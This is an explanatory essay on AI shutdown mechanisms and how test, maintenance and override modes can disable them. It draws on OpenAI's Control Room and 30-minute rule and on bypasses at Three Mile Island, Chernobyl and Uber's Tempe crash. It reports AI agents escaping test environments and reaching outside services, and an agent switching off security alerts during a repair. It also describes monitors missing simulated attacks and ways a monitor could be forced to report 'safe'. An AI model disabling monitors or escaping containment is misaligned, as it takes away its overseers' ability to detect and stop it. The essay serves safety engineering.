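# Whether test, maintenance and override modes can be prevented from disabling an AI shutdown mechanism

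## AI shutdown mechanisms and the modes that suspend them

An AI shutdown mechanism is the chain of software, equipment and people that stops or pauses an AI system when it becomes dangerous. The press usually calls it a kill switch. Engineers call the chain's job (here, stopping the system) its safety function, and they call any occasion that requires it a demand. Interest in these mechanisms grew in 2026, after AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human involvement, broke out of test environments at OpenAI. Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have since developed their own kill switches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

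A shutdown mechanism is idle almost all the time, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until the mechanism is needed. For example, a password may have expired, or the stop command may be addressed to a server that no longer exists. The usual remedy is a proof test, which is run periodically to reveal hidden failures. The consultant Goryachev (2026) writes in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* that "a shutdown plan nobody has tested is a belief." The trade publication TechTarget recommends regular drills on agents already in service, in which staff time the response, verify that the agent loses its credentials and check that it cannot ignore the stop signal.

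A complete test of a shutdown mechanism stops the system and interrupts its work. Testers therefore often disable the final step, the shutdown itself, and check the rest. Repairers switch off whatever part they are repairing. In both cases, the mechanism cannot shut the system down until somebody remembers to switch the disabled part back on.

Suppose that a shutdown mechanism develops a hidden fault about once in ten years and that staff test it once a year. A fault that starts at a random moment lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so faults disable the mechanism about 5% of the time. If each test also takes the mechanism out of service for a day, that adds roughly 0.3%. Weekly tests would cut the downtime from faults to about 0.1% but raise the downtime from testing to 14%. These two kinds of downtime make up most of what engineers call the probability of failure on demand,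 the chance that the safety function does not act when it should. Better testing alone cannot reduce both. It is an open question whether design can eliminate the second kind, so that no test, repair or override disables the mechanism, or whether people can only keep it small.

### Detection, decision and stopping element

A shutdown mechanism has three parts: detection of a problem, a decision about whether to stop the system, and a stopping element that carries out the stop. If any one of them fails, the system keeps running. Sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which companies run agents, are not part of this mechanism because they limit what an agent can reach but do not stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats sandboxes and shutdown mechanisms as separate layers of protection.

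AI companies increasingly use other AI models for detection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The first is a set of activation probes, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. A reviewing model then examines the agent's reasoning and tool use, and an investigative agent can read the full transcript to judge whether a person should step in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Such monitors miss attacks even when they are switched on. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and only eight were caught every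 time.

A person or a program can trigger a shutdown. TechTarget describes a manual button on an operator's dashboard, which it regards as a last resort, and "circuit breakers" that automatically halt an agent once it exceeds a limit on spending or request rate.

Stopping elements differ in what they take away from the system:

- **Ending jobs.** The operator terminates the running process. A milder version, the session quarantine, suspends one thread of work so that staff can resume it later. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account.
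- **Revoking credentials.** The agent loses the keys and tokens with which it logs in to other services. It may go on computing, but those services refuse it. An agent that has got hold of other keys keeps whatever access they give.
- **Cutting network access.** The system can still run, but it can no longer act on anything outside its own machines.
- **Withdrawing permission to compute.** The machines produce output only while they hold a valid authorization. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 to build this into AI chips, which would not run without an operating licence.
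- **Disconnecting power.** Someone turns off the servers.

Cutting the power is the surest of these mechanisms for a single machine, but a powerful AI system runs across many computers. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull." Companies load copies of the same model onto many servers. Each copy may answer requests from many jobs, and one job may draw on several models. Turning off one server to stop a job interrupts other people's harmless work, and the job can continue elsewhere. A company that builds an agent on another company's model has even less control. Goryachev points out that it can shut down its own integration, but the provider still controls the model.

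OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central permission service of the same name, announced in November 2026, for the company's research computers. Each research job gets an identification number, which it sends whenever it requests output from a model. The request goes to the inference engine, the software and processors that run the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job may continue and refuses the request if someone has stopped the job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that the check sits in the inference engines because they share a few uniform paths, whereas researchers' own code is scattered and changes constantly. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a stopped job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model.

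OpenAI says the stop takes effect within 35 seconds. It attributes the delay to a cache of recent permissions, which lets the engines run without waiting for a new answer each time. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. Models that serve customers have separate take-down systems, so even one company has more than one shutdown mechanism to test and repair.

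### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Those 35 seconds begin only once a person or a system has decided to stop. OpenAI's procedure for making that decision is public because the company changed it after agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The main source is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026.

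The monitors run while the model works, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after they surface worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert has the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity". In August the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, a stronger model, it covered every use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

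Goryachev stresses that the 30 minutes are the time allowed for verifying an alert, not the time the stop takes. Together, OpenAI's two targets allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and the order to pause.

The rule rightly requires a pause when there is doubt. But when the responders rule that an alert is false, they override the shutdown mechanism by keeping it from acting on what its own detection part has reported as a demand. The override does no harm if they are right, because there was no demand, but if they are wrong, the safety function fails even though every component works. The rule as OpenAI published it also binds only people, so the run does not halt by itself when the half hour is up.

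An incident on 20 September tested the arrangement. An agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor raised the alarm after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a report by the Romanian news agency Mediafax. Detection worked, and most of the delay came after a person had started to look, so the claim in the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the kill switch failed is too broad. OpenAI later revised its intervention procedures, which suggests the decision was the weak part, though a slow stopping element may have contributed.

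OpenAI's review of the incident also found a way that a false-alarm ruling can be wrong. Mediafax reports that in some cases, an agent's failure to find the information it wanted was taken as a sign that its attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had already reached outside services. The monitor also did not always give such cases the severity rating OpenAI expected. The 30-minute rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a rating that is too low can exempt a case from the rule without anyone ruling on it.

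The largest change since then is Control Room. A monitor can now send it an order to stop a job without waiting for a person, depending on the details and severity of the case. This moves towards the "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" that OpenAI set as an aim in August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). People are still involved, however. OpenAI's October description of its monitoring ends with a human response, and in August it promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

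### Test mode, maintenance mode, bypass and override

A bypass is a state, set deliberately, in which all or part of a safety function cannot act. In software, a bypass often depends on a flag, a stored value that a program reads to decide whether the protection is active. Running a model outside Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping AI models, would amount to a bypass because a stop order would have no engine to act on. OpenAI constantly checks for such models, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

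Testing and maintenance are the two most common reasons for a bypass. People use test mode to check whether the shutdown mechanism works or to evaluate what the AI system can do, and some protection may be off while they do so. In an evaluation, testers may want the system's safeguards off because the safeguards could hide what the model can do. For example, OpenAI ran its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that protect its public products and without its monitors of the models' reasoning.

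In maintenance mode, people repair or change the shutdown mechanism or the AI system, and some protection may be off while they do. AI agents can now do this work too. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent that was fixing a testing system switched off alerts meant for the security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

An override is a command that stops the shutdown mechanism from acting on a demand. It is given in response to one particular alarm, unlike a bypass, which is set in advance and blocks any demand that comes while it lasts. The false-alarm ruling under the 30-minute rule is one example, and OpenAI has described a small, everyday one. A monitor of long-running sessions can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This leaves the judgment to someone who wants the work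 finished.

Writers on AI use "override" in two opposite senses. A "human override" often means a person's command that stops the AI system, while TechTarget warns of an agent "overriding" its own kill switch, which defeats the stop. From here on, "override" means only a command to block or cancel a stop, whoever gives it, and a human command that halts the AI is called a "stop command".

### Three positions and two forms of prevention

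People who design and run safety equipment have disagreed for a long time about how to treat these modes, and their answers fall into three positions:

1. **Manage the bypass.** Tests and repairs will always require switching something off, so organisations should permit it under strict rules on who may do it, for how long and with what protection in its place.
2. **Test without a bypass.** Designers should give the mechanism several channels, independent paths that can each call for or carry out the stop, so that staff can check one while the others stand ready.
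3. **Limit the bypass physically.** Designers should use interlocks, devices that make one condition impossible while another holds, so that no command can disable the stop while the system is able to do harm.

The first position accepts that the disabled state exists and relies on people to handle it well. The other two aim, at least in part, at structural prevention, which means designing the system so that the disabled state cannot arise, or cannot coexist with danger, whatever people or software decide. In the strong form, no setting, command or repair procedure leads to the disabled state. In the weak form, people can reach that state, but only when the system is harmless. For example, a technician might be able to open the cabinet that holds the stopping element only after the servers have lost power.

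The strong form is hard to reconcile with repair because a part removed for repair cannot stop anything, so a design that claims the strong form must have another part ready to take over. The weak form avoids this difficulty but requires a reliable way to decide what counts as harmless. A server without power is clearly harmless, but it is unclear whether a model running in a sandbox is.

Control Room has a feature that resembles the weak form. If the service fails or an attacker disables it, the inference engines deny every request until it works again. Engineers call this design fail-safe because losing a signal or permission halts the system. Technicians can therefore take Control Room down for repair without leaving models running beyond its control. The Insider reported that, at launch, this applied to research on the most advanced models, and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the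 rest. The feature still falls short of structural prevention, because the refusal depends on code in the inference engines, which people can change, and it does not affect models run outside the system. Halting all research whenever the service breaks also gives everyone waiting for it a reason to want a way to bypass it.

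## Accidents in which a safety function had been switched off for a test or repair

AI companies have published little about how their shutdown mechanisms fail, so most of the evidence on bypasses comes from older industries, such as nuclear power and car making, that also have to test and repair their safety systems. After serious accidents, official investigators have reconstructed what staff had switched off, why they did it and how much it mattered. Their findings are more complicated than the popular accounts, because a bypass may be in place during an accident but contribute little to it.

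### How a bypass does harm

A bypass can leave a system unprotected in several ways, and an override adds one more:

- Staff forget to remove it. An engineer blocks the stop command for a test, finishes the test and goes home. The mechanism stays dead until the next test or the next demand.
- It covers more than the work needs. To repair one monitor, someone switches off monitoring for a whole cluster of servers, or switches it off for a day when the job takes an hour.
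- Nobody can see it. The operator's dashboard looks the same whether or not the stop works, so people rely on a protection they do not have.
- It removes several protections at once. Two protections may look independent but depend on the same setting, and entering test mode then disables both.
- The test checks something other than the real stop. A drill with the last step blocked can show that the stop command leaves the dashboard, but it can't show that the servers obey.
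- Overrides become routine. When most alarms are false, operators get used to cancelling them and eventually cancel a real one.

Forgetting to switch the mechanism back on after a test is a particular problem because testing more often does not reduce the total time it is left off. Suppose again that staff test the mechanism once a year, and that they forget to switch it back on after one test in a hundred. If the next test reveals the mistake, the mechanism is off for one year in a hundred, or 1% of the time. That is about three times the 0.3% of the time it is off for a planned one-day test each year. With weekly tests, each mistake lasts only a week, but staff make 52 times as many, so the total is still 1%. To reduce it, staff have to forget less often or notice the mistake before the next test.

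### Three Mile Island, 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, mechanical faults at its second reactor cut off the normal flow of water to the steam generators, which carry away the reactor's heat. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a closed valve in each of the two pipes leading from them blocked the water.

Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running but missed two panel lights showing that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the operators found the problem and opened the valves.

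Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps. They seem to have forgotten to reopen them, although nobody has proved this, and someone may instead have closed the valves by mistake after the test. The plant's licence did not allow it to run with both valves closed.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found in its official account, *The Need For Change* (1979), that staff made no systematic check of the plant's valves at shift changes. If the test was to blame, several shifts therefore took over a plant without emergency water and had no routine for discovering the problem. Tags for out-of-service equipment hung across the control room's instrument panel, and a shift supervisor testified that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit. Staff used to seeing that many alarms could easily overlook a light signalling a closed valve.

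The pump test had two weaknesses. It blocked both pipes, even though each was meant to back up the other. And because the valves were closed, operators could confirm that the pumps ran but not that water reached the steam generators. On 28 March the pumps ran as they had in the test, and the closed valves again blocked the water.

However, the closed valves caused little of the damage. A relief valve opened when the pressure in the reactor rose and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. The emergency cooling system started up to replace the water, but the operators misread the situation and cut it back. The steam generators had no water for the first eight minutes, but the President's Commission agreed with other investigators that the accident would still have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on in the early stages.

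Cutting back the cooling was an override. The commission did not think "operator error" explained it. The operators' training had hardly prepared them for a serious accident, and the written procedures were so confusing that a reader could think they recommended what the operators did. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had noticed that operators in a similar accident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged that operators get clear instructions, but none followed.

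Roger Mattson, a director at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the investigators that people in his field had assumed "the operator was a force for good". Anyone who believes that operators can only improve on what the equipment does will see no danger in letting them overrule a safety function.

### Chernobyl, 1986

In *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), commonly known as INSAG-7, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), revised its view of the accident. The usual account is that reckless operators switched off the safety systems for an experiment and the reactor exploded. Soviet experts said roughly this at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, and the group initially found their account plausible and repeated much of it.

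Before a routine shutdown, the operators at Chernobyl were preparing to test how long the turbines would keep spinning and powering the cooling pumps after the plant lost its main power supply, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

The reactor's shutdown mechanism was a set of neutron-absorbing rods, which operators also moved in and out to control the power. In an emergency, a button or an automatic signal drove the rods into the core, which took up to 18 seconds. Staff could bypass some of the automatic signals by connecting wires to terminals within easy reach, and the operating rules sometimes allowed this.

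At 14:00 on 25 April, the staff isolated the emergency cooling system. At 00:28 the next morning, while they were switching between methods of power control, the reactor's power dropped to about 30 megawatts or less. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but the staff could raise the power to only 200, and they withdrew almost all the control rods to do it. At 00:43 they blocked the signal that would stop the reactor if both of its turbines shut down. The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later, an engineer pressed the emergency stop button. A Soviet commission of inquiry could not establish why. The rods began to move in, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

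The 1986 account held that the staff had disabled three protections. The advisory group's later verdict on each of them is quite different:

| Protection | What the staff did | Account of 1986 | Verdict of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling | Isolated it for about 11 hours, with the chief engineer's approval | A violation of procedures | Permissible in principle and without effect on the accident, but far too long |
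| Automatic stop when both turbines shut down | Blocked it, as normal procedures required at low power | "This trip would have saved the reactor" | The stop might well have destroyed the reactor a little earlier |
| Automatic stop when water in the steam drums runs low | Failed to switch to the stricter of two settings | Disabled | Not disabled, since the other setting stayed in force |

A fault in the control rods explains the verdict on the turbine signal. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it, and when the rod was fully raised, a column of water filled the channel beneath the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, power rose in the lower part of the core. An automatic shutdown at the start of the test would have sent the same rods into the same core only half a minute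 sooner.

The shutdown mechanism was therefore probably useless or harmful for most of the last hour. The Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA published as an annex, believed that from about half past midnight nobody could have used the emergency stop without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. This condition arose because the operators were running the reactor with too few control rods inside, not because of a bypass.

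The operating reactivity margin expresses the number of rods still in the core. The minimum was the equivalent of 15 rods, and a calculation after the accident put the margin just before the test at eight. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the margin stood about 50 metres from the control desk, needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result and had become unreliable that night. The operators also thought that the limit served to keep the power evenly spread and did not realise that the emergency stop depended on it. The fault in the rods had been known since 1983, when it came to light at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The reactor's chief design engineer informed the other plants and announced changes but never made them.

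The advisory group thought that the rods had probably played a decisive part but conceded that nobody may ever know for certain what the final step was. It did not clear the operators of blame, because they had changed the test conditions on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Emergency cooling was off for eleven hours, much longer than the test needed, and the group took this as a sign that people at the plant treated the disabling of protections "rather lightly". In the annex, the Soviet commission judged the isolation of the cooling system more harshly than the main text does, considering it a breach of the operating procedures regardless of who had approved it. The group and the commission agreed that the isolation made no difference to the outcome.

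After the accident, the Soviet authorities told the group that they had introduced a two-key system to keep staff from bypassing the emergency protection while a reactor was at power. This was sensible but would not have saved Chernobyl's fourth reactor, because the most important condition could arise without a bypass. Other changes addressed that condition more directly by making the rods move faster and displaying the margin in the control room.

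AI developers could make the same mistake if they track only official bypasses. Even if a company forbids anyone to switch off its shutdown mechanism and every setting is correct, it might still lose the ability to stop an agent, for example because the agent has moved its work to servers that the mechanism does not cover.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

The case closest to AI shutdown mechanisms is a road accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), in which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency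 that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

Uber had suspended one safety function and weakened another. It had arranged for the first, Volvo's City Safety, to switch off whenever Uber's software was in control. City Safety warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. Streetsblog USA reported Uber's explanation that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of Volvo's brakes.

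The second was emergency braking in Uber's own software. When the software detected a situation that called for very hard or abrupt braking, it waited one second before acting, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber called this "action suppression" and introduced it because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It amounted to a built-in override that blocked every emergency stop for a second, whether or not the hazard was real. After that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

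The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second. It sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

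The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk management as a contributing cause, and it found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

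Volvo simulated the crash in 20 variations with City Safety switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have warned the operator 2.5 seconds before impact, about a second and a half before the operator actually looked up, and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph for pedestrians, which would have left the car at roughly 15 mph.

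The effect of Uber's one-second delay is harder to estimate. The car travelled about 22 metres between the software detecting the emergency and the impact. If it had braked as hard as Uber allowed over nearly all of that distance, it would have hit Herzberg at around 20 mph. This rough figure ignores the software's separate limit on how abruptly braking could build up, so removing the delay alone would have slowed the car less. But pedestrians are far more likely to survive a collision at 15 or 20 mph than at 39, and bypassing Volvo's system probably contributed more to this accident than blocking any one protection did to those at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

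Uber set this bypass and kept it in place deliberately. Its engineers had decided that the operator would replace the missing protections, but the company then made that job harder. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, Fortune (2019) reported. The software did not alert the remaining operator when it began to suppress braking. She was also supervising a car that almost always drove itself without trouble, on a route that Uber's fleet had completed about 50,000 times. People who supervise a reliable machine usually stop watching it over time, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency.

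After the crash, Uber enabled Volvo's warning and braking systems while its own software was driving, and let that software brake hard even when braking could only lessen the impact. The original bypass had therefore disabled more than the tests required, although Uber may have needed time to make the two systems work together.

Uber's one-second delay, like the half hour in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, gave someone time to rule out a false alarm while the danger continued. OpenAI's rule is safer because it ends in a pause if doubt remains, whereas Uber's car was not meant to brake hard at all once it could no longer avoid the collision. Both companies accepted slower responses to real emergencies in return for fewer unnecessary stops.

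### The lack of a public AI case

No case is publicly known in which a test or maintenance mode disabled an AI shutdown mechanism. This is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. These mechanisms are new, and a company that finds its own switched off has little reason to announce it. If nobody needed the mechanism while it was off, there would be no accident to investigate. A thorough search of incident records might also find a case.

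Two incidents at OpenAI come close to this kind of accident. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while the monitors of the models' reasoning were off, and in the other incident an agent silenced security alerts during a repair. In both cases the missing protections were for detecting problems, and neither incident is known to have disabled the part that carries out a shutdown.

*The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, a 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, describes an invented but plausible case in which the off switch itself is removed. A company releases an AI tool that summarises documents, with a software flag that lets engineers turn it off if the launch goes badly. The launch goes well. At the end of the quarter, an automated clean-up program proposes deleting the flag as redundant, and an engineer approves. Six weeks later, at two in the morning, the supplier of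 the underlying model updates it, and the tool begins inserting made-up clauses into legal documents. The engineer on call can now turn the tool off only by releasing a new version of the software.

In this scenario, routine maintenance permanently deletes the flag that serves as the kill switch because nobody has recorded its purpose. A list of active bypasses would not reveal the problem, since nobody has set one. A drill in which staff tried to switch the tool off would reveal it at once. Related software failures have happened outside AI, most famously with the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and at the trading firm Knight Capital.

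### What the accidents have in common

In all three accidents, the dangerous process kept running while a safety function was disabled. Three Mile Island operated with its emergency water blocked, Chernobyl ran at half power for 11 hours without emergency cooling, and Uber's car drove through Tempe at up to 45 mph. An interlock like the one the third position recommends would have allowed each bypass only in a safe state, for instance by preventing the Three Mile Island reactor from running while both emergency water valves were closed. Uber's car had the opposite arrangement, in which Volvo's automatic braking switched off when the experimental software took over.

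The organisations also relied on people to compensate for the disabled safety functions, but those people lacked information or weren't paying attention. The operator at Three Mile Island could not see an indicator light because a tag covered it, and the operators at Chernobyl had no up-to-date figure for the reactor's reactivity margin. Some rules require control rooms to display bypasses for this reason. A display would not have been enough in Tempe, where the operator was looking at her phone.

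Two of the three bypasses had been approved. Chernobyl's chief engineer had authorised the isolation of the emergency cooling, and Uber had built its bypass into the car's design. Anyone who requires permission for bypasses therefore also has to specify what the approver must check, such as how long the bypass will last and whether the substitute protection works.

These cases show that bypasses can contribute to accidents, but not how often they do. Investigators study a bypass when something has gone wrong, while thousands of others go unnoticed because staff restore the protection before it is needed. The same three accidents could have happened whether one bypass in ten thousand ended badly or one in ten million. To estimate the rate, researchers would need records of all bypasses, including the harmless ones, and AI companies do not publish such records.

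## The case for allowing bypasses and managing them

Chemical plants and refineries have long permitted bypasses under strict rules. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* lists the usual occasions for a bypass, including start-up, testing, repair and the replacement of faulty instruments. Elliott works for Schneider Electric, which sells bypass software, but the list is uncontroversial.

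The best argument for allowing bypasses is that people may improvise their own when they have no official one. A plant may run for years between planned shutdowns. If staff may not switch off a sensor while the plant is running, they have to stop it for every test, postpone the test until the next shutdown, or improvise a bypass. In 1984, US regulators sent nuclear plants a notice about wires that workers disconnect or add during tests. An improvised bypass has no time limit and appears on no display, and perhaps only one person knows about it. An AI engineer who deletes a line of code "for five minutes" to test a stop command creates the same problem.

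### What a bypass costs

The cost of a bypass is easy to estimate for a shutdown mechanism with a single channel. Suppose that hidden faults occur at a constant rate and that each test finds and repairs them. Shortly after a test, the channel almost certainly works. The chance that it has failed then grows steadily until the next test, when it is about the failure rate times the test interval. Its average over the whole interval is half of that. While the channel is bypassed it cannot act at all, so the fraction of time in bypass is simply added:

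probability of failure on demand ≈ (failure rate × test interval ÷ 2) + fraction of time in bypass

With one hidden failure per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the results are as follows:

| Time in bypass per year | From hidden faults | From the bypass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| 48 hours | 0.0044 | 0.0055 | 0.0099 |
| 30 days, because someone forgot to remove it | 0.0044 | 0.0822 | 0.087 |

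A two-day bypass more than doubles the probability of failure, and a bypass forgotten for a month multiplies it by 20. The formula assumes that demands are equally likely at any time, so the true probability is higher if they tend to come during tests.

Even so, banning the 48-hour bypass would make this mechanism less reliable if staff could then test the channel only at a planned shutdown every five years. Hidden faults alone would give a 0.022 probability that the channel is unavailable when needed, more than twice the 0.0099 with a yearly test and the bypass.

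The formula also shows why a bypass should be short. A shorter bypass reduces the time without protection and makes frequent testing practical. If every test requires a bypass of the same length, the total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at a test interval of √(2 × bypass length ÷ failure rate). For a 48-hour bypass, the best interval is about 13 months. If staff can cut the bypass to one hour, the best interval falls to about two months, and the probability of failure drops to 0.0014, a seventh of its value with the 48-hour bypass.

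*Using Time-at-Risk to Set Maximum Time That an IPL Can Be Bypassed* (Bridges, 2022) turns the second term into a limit for each independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that works without the others. Engineers know a safeguard's probability of failure only to about the nearest power of ten, so Bridges lets a probability of 0.01 rise to 0.03 before treating the safeguard as one of a worse class. The difference of 0.02 is the fraction of a year that the safeguard may be bypassed, or 7.3 days. A safeguard rated at 0.1 may be off for 73 days, but one rated at 0.001 for only about 18 hours, so the most reliable safeguards get the least time. These limits are generous, since using all the allowed time triples the nominal probability of failure.

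They also assume at most one demand a year. If an AI company had to stop an agent once a month, a mechanism with a failure probability of 0.087 would miss about one stop a year. Companies that have to stop agents often need much shorter limits than chemical plants do.

### The rules in IEC 61511

The process industry's main rules on bypasses are in IEC 61511, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission for the automatic systems that bring a plant to a safe state. The first edition appeared in 2003 and the second in 2016. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reprints the first part of the 2003 edition unchanged. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) describes the changes in the second edition, and Elliott and the trade site Instrumentation Tools quote many of the new clauses.

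| Subject | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Key locks or passwords must protect bypass switches | Protection against unauthorised use, for example keys or passwords together with management controls |
| Time | Staff must finish a repair within the time assumed in the reliability calculation, or bring the plant to a safe state | The plant must define a maximum time in bypass for repairs and tests |
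| Compensation | During repair of a part with no backup, other measures must reduce the risk at least as much as the working system did | Every bypass needs compensating measures, and a hazard analysis must find them adequate |
| Visibility | An alarm, a procedure or both must alert the operator | Every bypass needs authorisation, an indication and an entry in a log |
| Return to service | The specification must say how staff will clear bypasses, and they must clear them all before the hazards are first present | Staff must run a proof test after a repair, and operators must know what to do before removing a bypass |

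Both editions also require alarms and the manual shutdown to keep working during a bypass, so operators can still see a dangerous reading and stop the plant by hand, although the automatic system no longer responds to it.

The standard has especially strict rules for "forcing", a kind of bypass in which an engineer uses the programming computer to fix a value in the safety system, for example by setting a tank's level reading to 50% whatever the sensor measures. Both editions forbid this in normal operation but allow it for maintenance. If the safety system stays in service during the maintenance, the engineer needs a written procedure and access controls. Editing a live configuration file so that an AI monitor always reports "safe" would be a close equivalent.

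A maximum bypass time needs sound reasoning behind it. Ed Marszal, the head of the safety consultancy Kenexis, says in a podcast that engineers commonly put 72 hours into their calculations so that a device that fails on a Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift, although the repair itself should take less than a day. The number was therefore chosen for staff convenience, though the calculation does check that the resulting risk is tolerable. Derbyshire criticises the opposite practice of assuming an eight-hour repair, which is often too optimistic. If the spare part isn't in stock, the bypass lasts far longer than the calculation allows, so the 2016 edition also requires plants to keep spare parts available.

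Compensating measures usually mean that a person takes over from the machine. Kenexis advises plants to write down which reading that person must watch, the value at which to act and what to do, and then to check whether anyone could do it in time. The benefit depends on how reliable the person is. If a watcher would stop the system nine times out of ten, the bypass term falls to a tenth of its original value, and the forgotten 30-day bypass gives a probability of 0.013 instead of 0.087. But a watcher is unlikely to stay alert during a bypass that everyone has forgotten.

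### Showing a bypass in the control room

US nuclear regulation concentrates on making bypasses visible. A rule that dates from the reforms after Three Mile Island requires plants to "provide for automatic indication of the bypassed and operable status of safety systems", as quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Regulatory Guide 1.47 is guidance on how to comply. It describes one method that NRC staff accept, according to the *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010), which announced the revised version. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no need to change the guide in 2015.

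A dispute over River Bend, a nuclear plant in Louisiana, most clearly shows the reasons for making the display automatic. *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (Schwencer, 1984), a letter to the plant's owner, set out the NRC staff's position on the control room. The panels showed when a safety system was out of service, but not always when something it depended on was. For example, the emergency diesel generators needed cooling water from another system. If workers took that system out of service, no indicator showed that the generators had lost their cooling water.

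The staff understood that the owner might add lights for such cases and have operators switch them on by hand. They still wanted automatic indication, because people who update status boards by hand make many mistakes. They conceded that automating every indication would be impractical or too expensive. The original guide required automatic indication only for conditions expected more than once a year. For the rest, a manual indicator and a test before the system returned to service might be enough.

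River Bend's problem could easily arise in AI. OpenAI's Control Room depends on monitors to trigger automatic stops. If the monitors are down for repair, Control Room still works and its own status light would be green, but nothing will trigger an automatic stop. A useful display would therefore show whether the whole chain is working, from detection to the component that carries out the stop, and would turn red when any part is unavailable.

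### A disarmed state for AI systems

An AI company could apply these rules by giving its shutdown mechanism a "disarmed" state, reserved for tests and repairs. The hypothetical design below illustrates how the industrial rules might work for a service like Control Room. Nobody has shown that it would reduce accidents.

Suppose that engineers want to check whether a monitor's stop orders reach the service, without killing a training run that has taken weeks. They request a disarmed state for that run alone. While it lasts, the service records each automatic stop order and displays it but does not carry it out. The design has these features:

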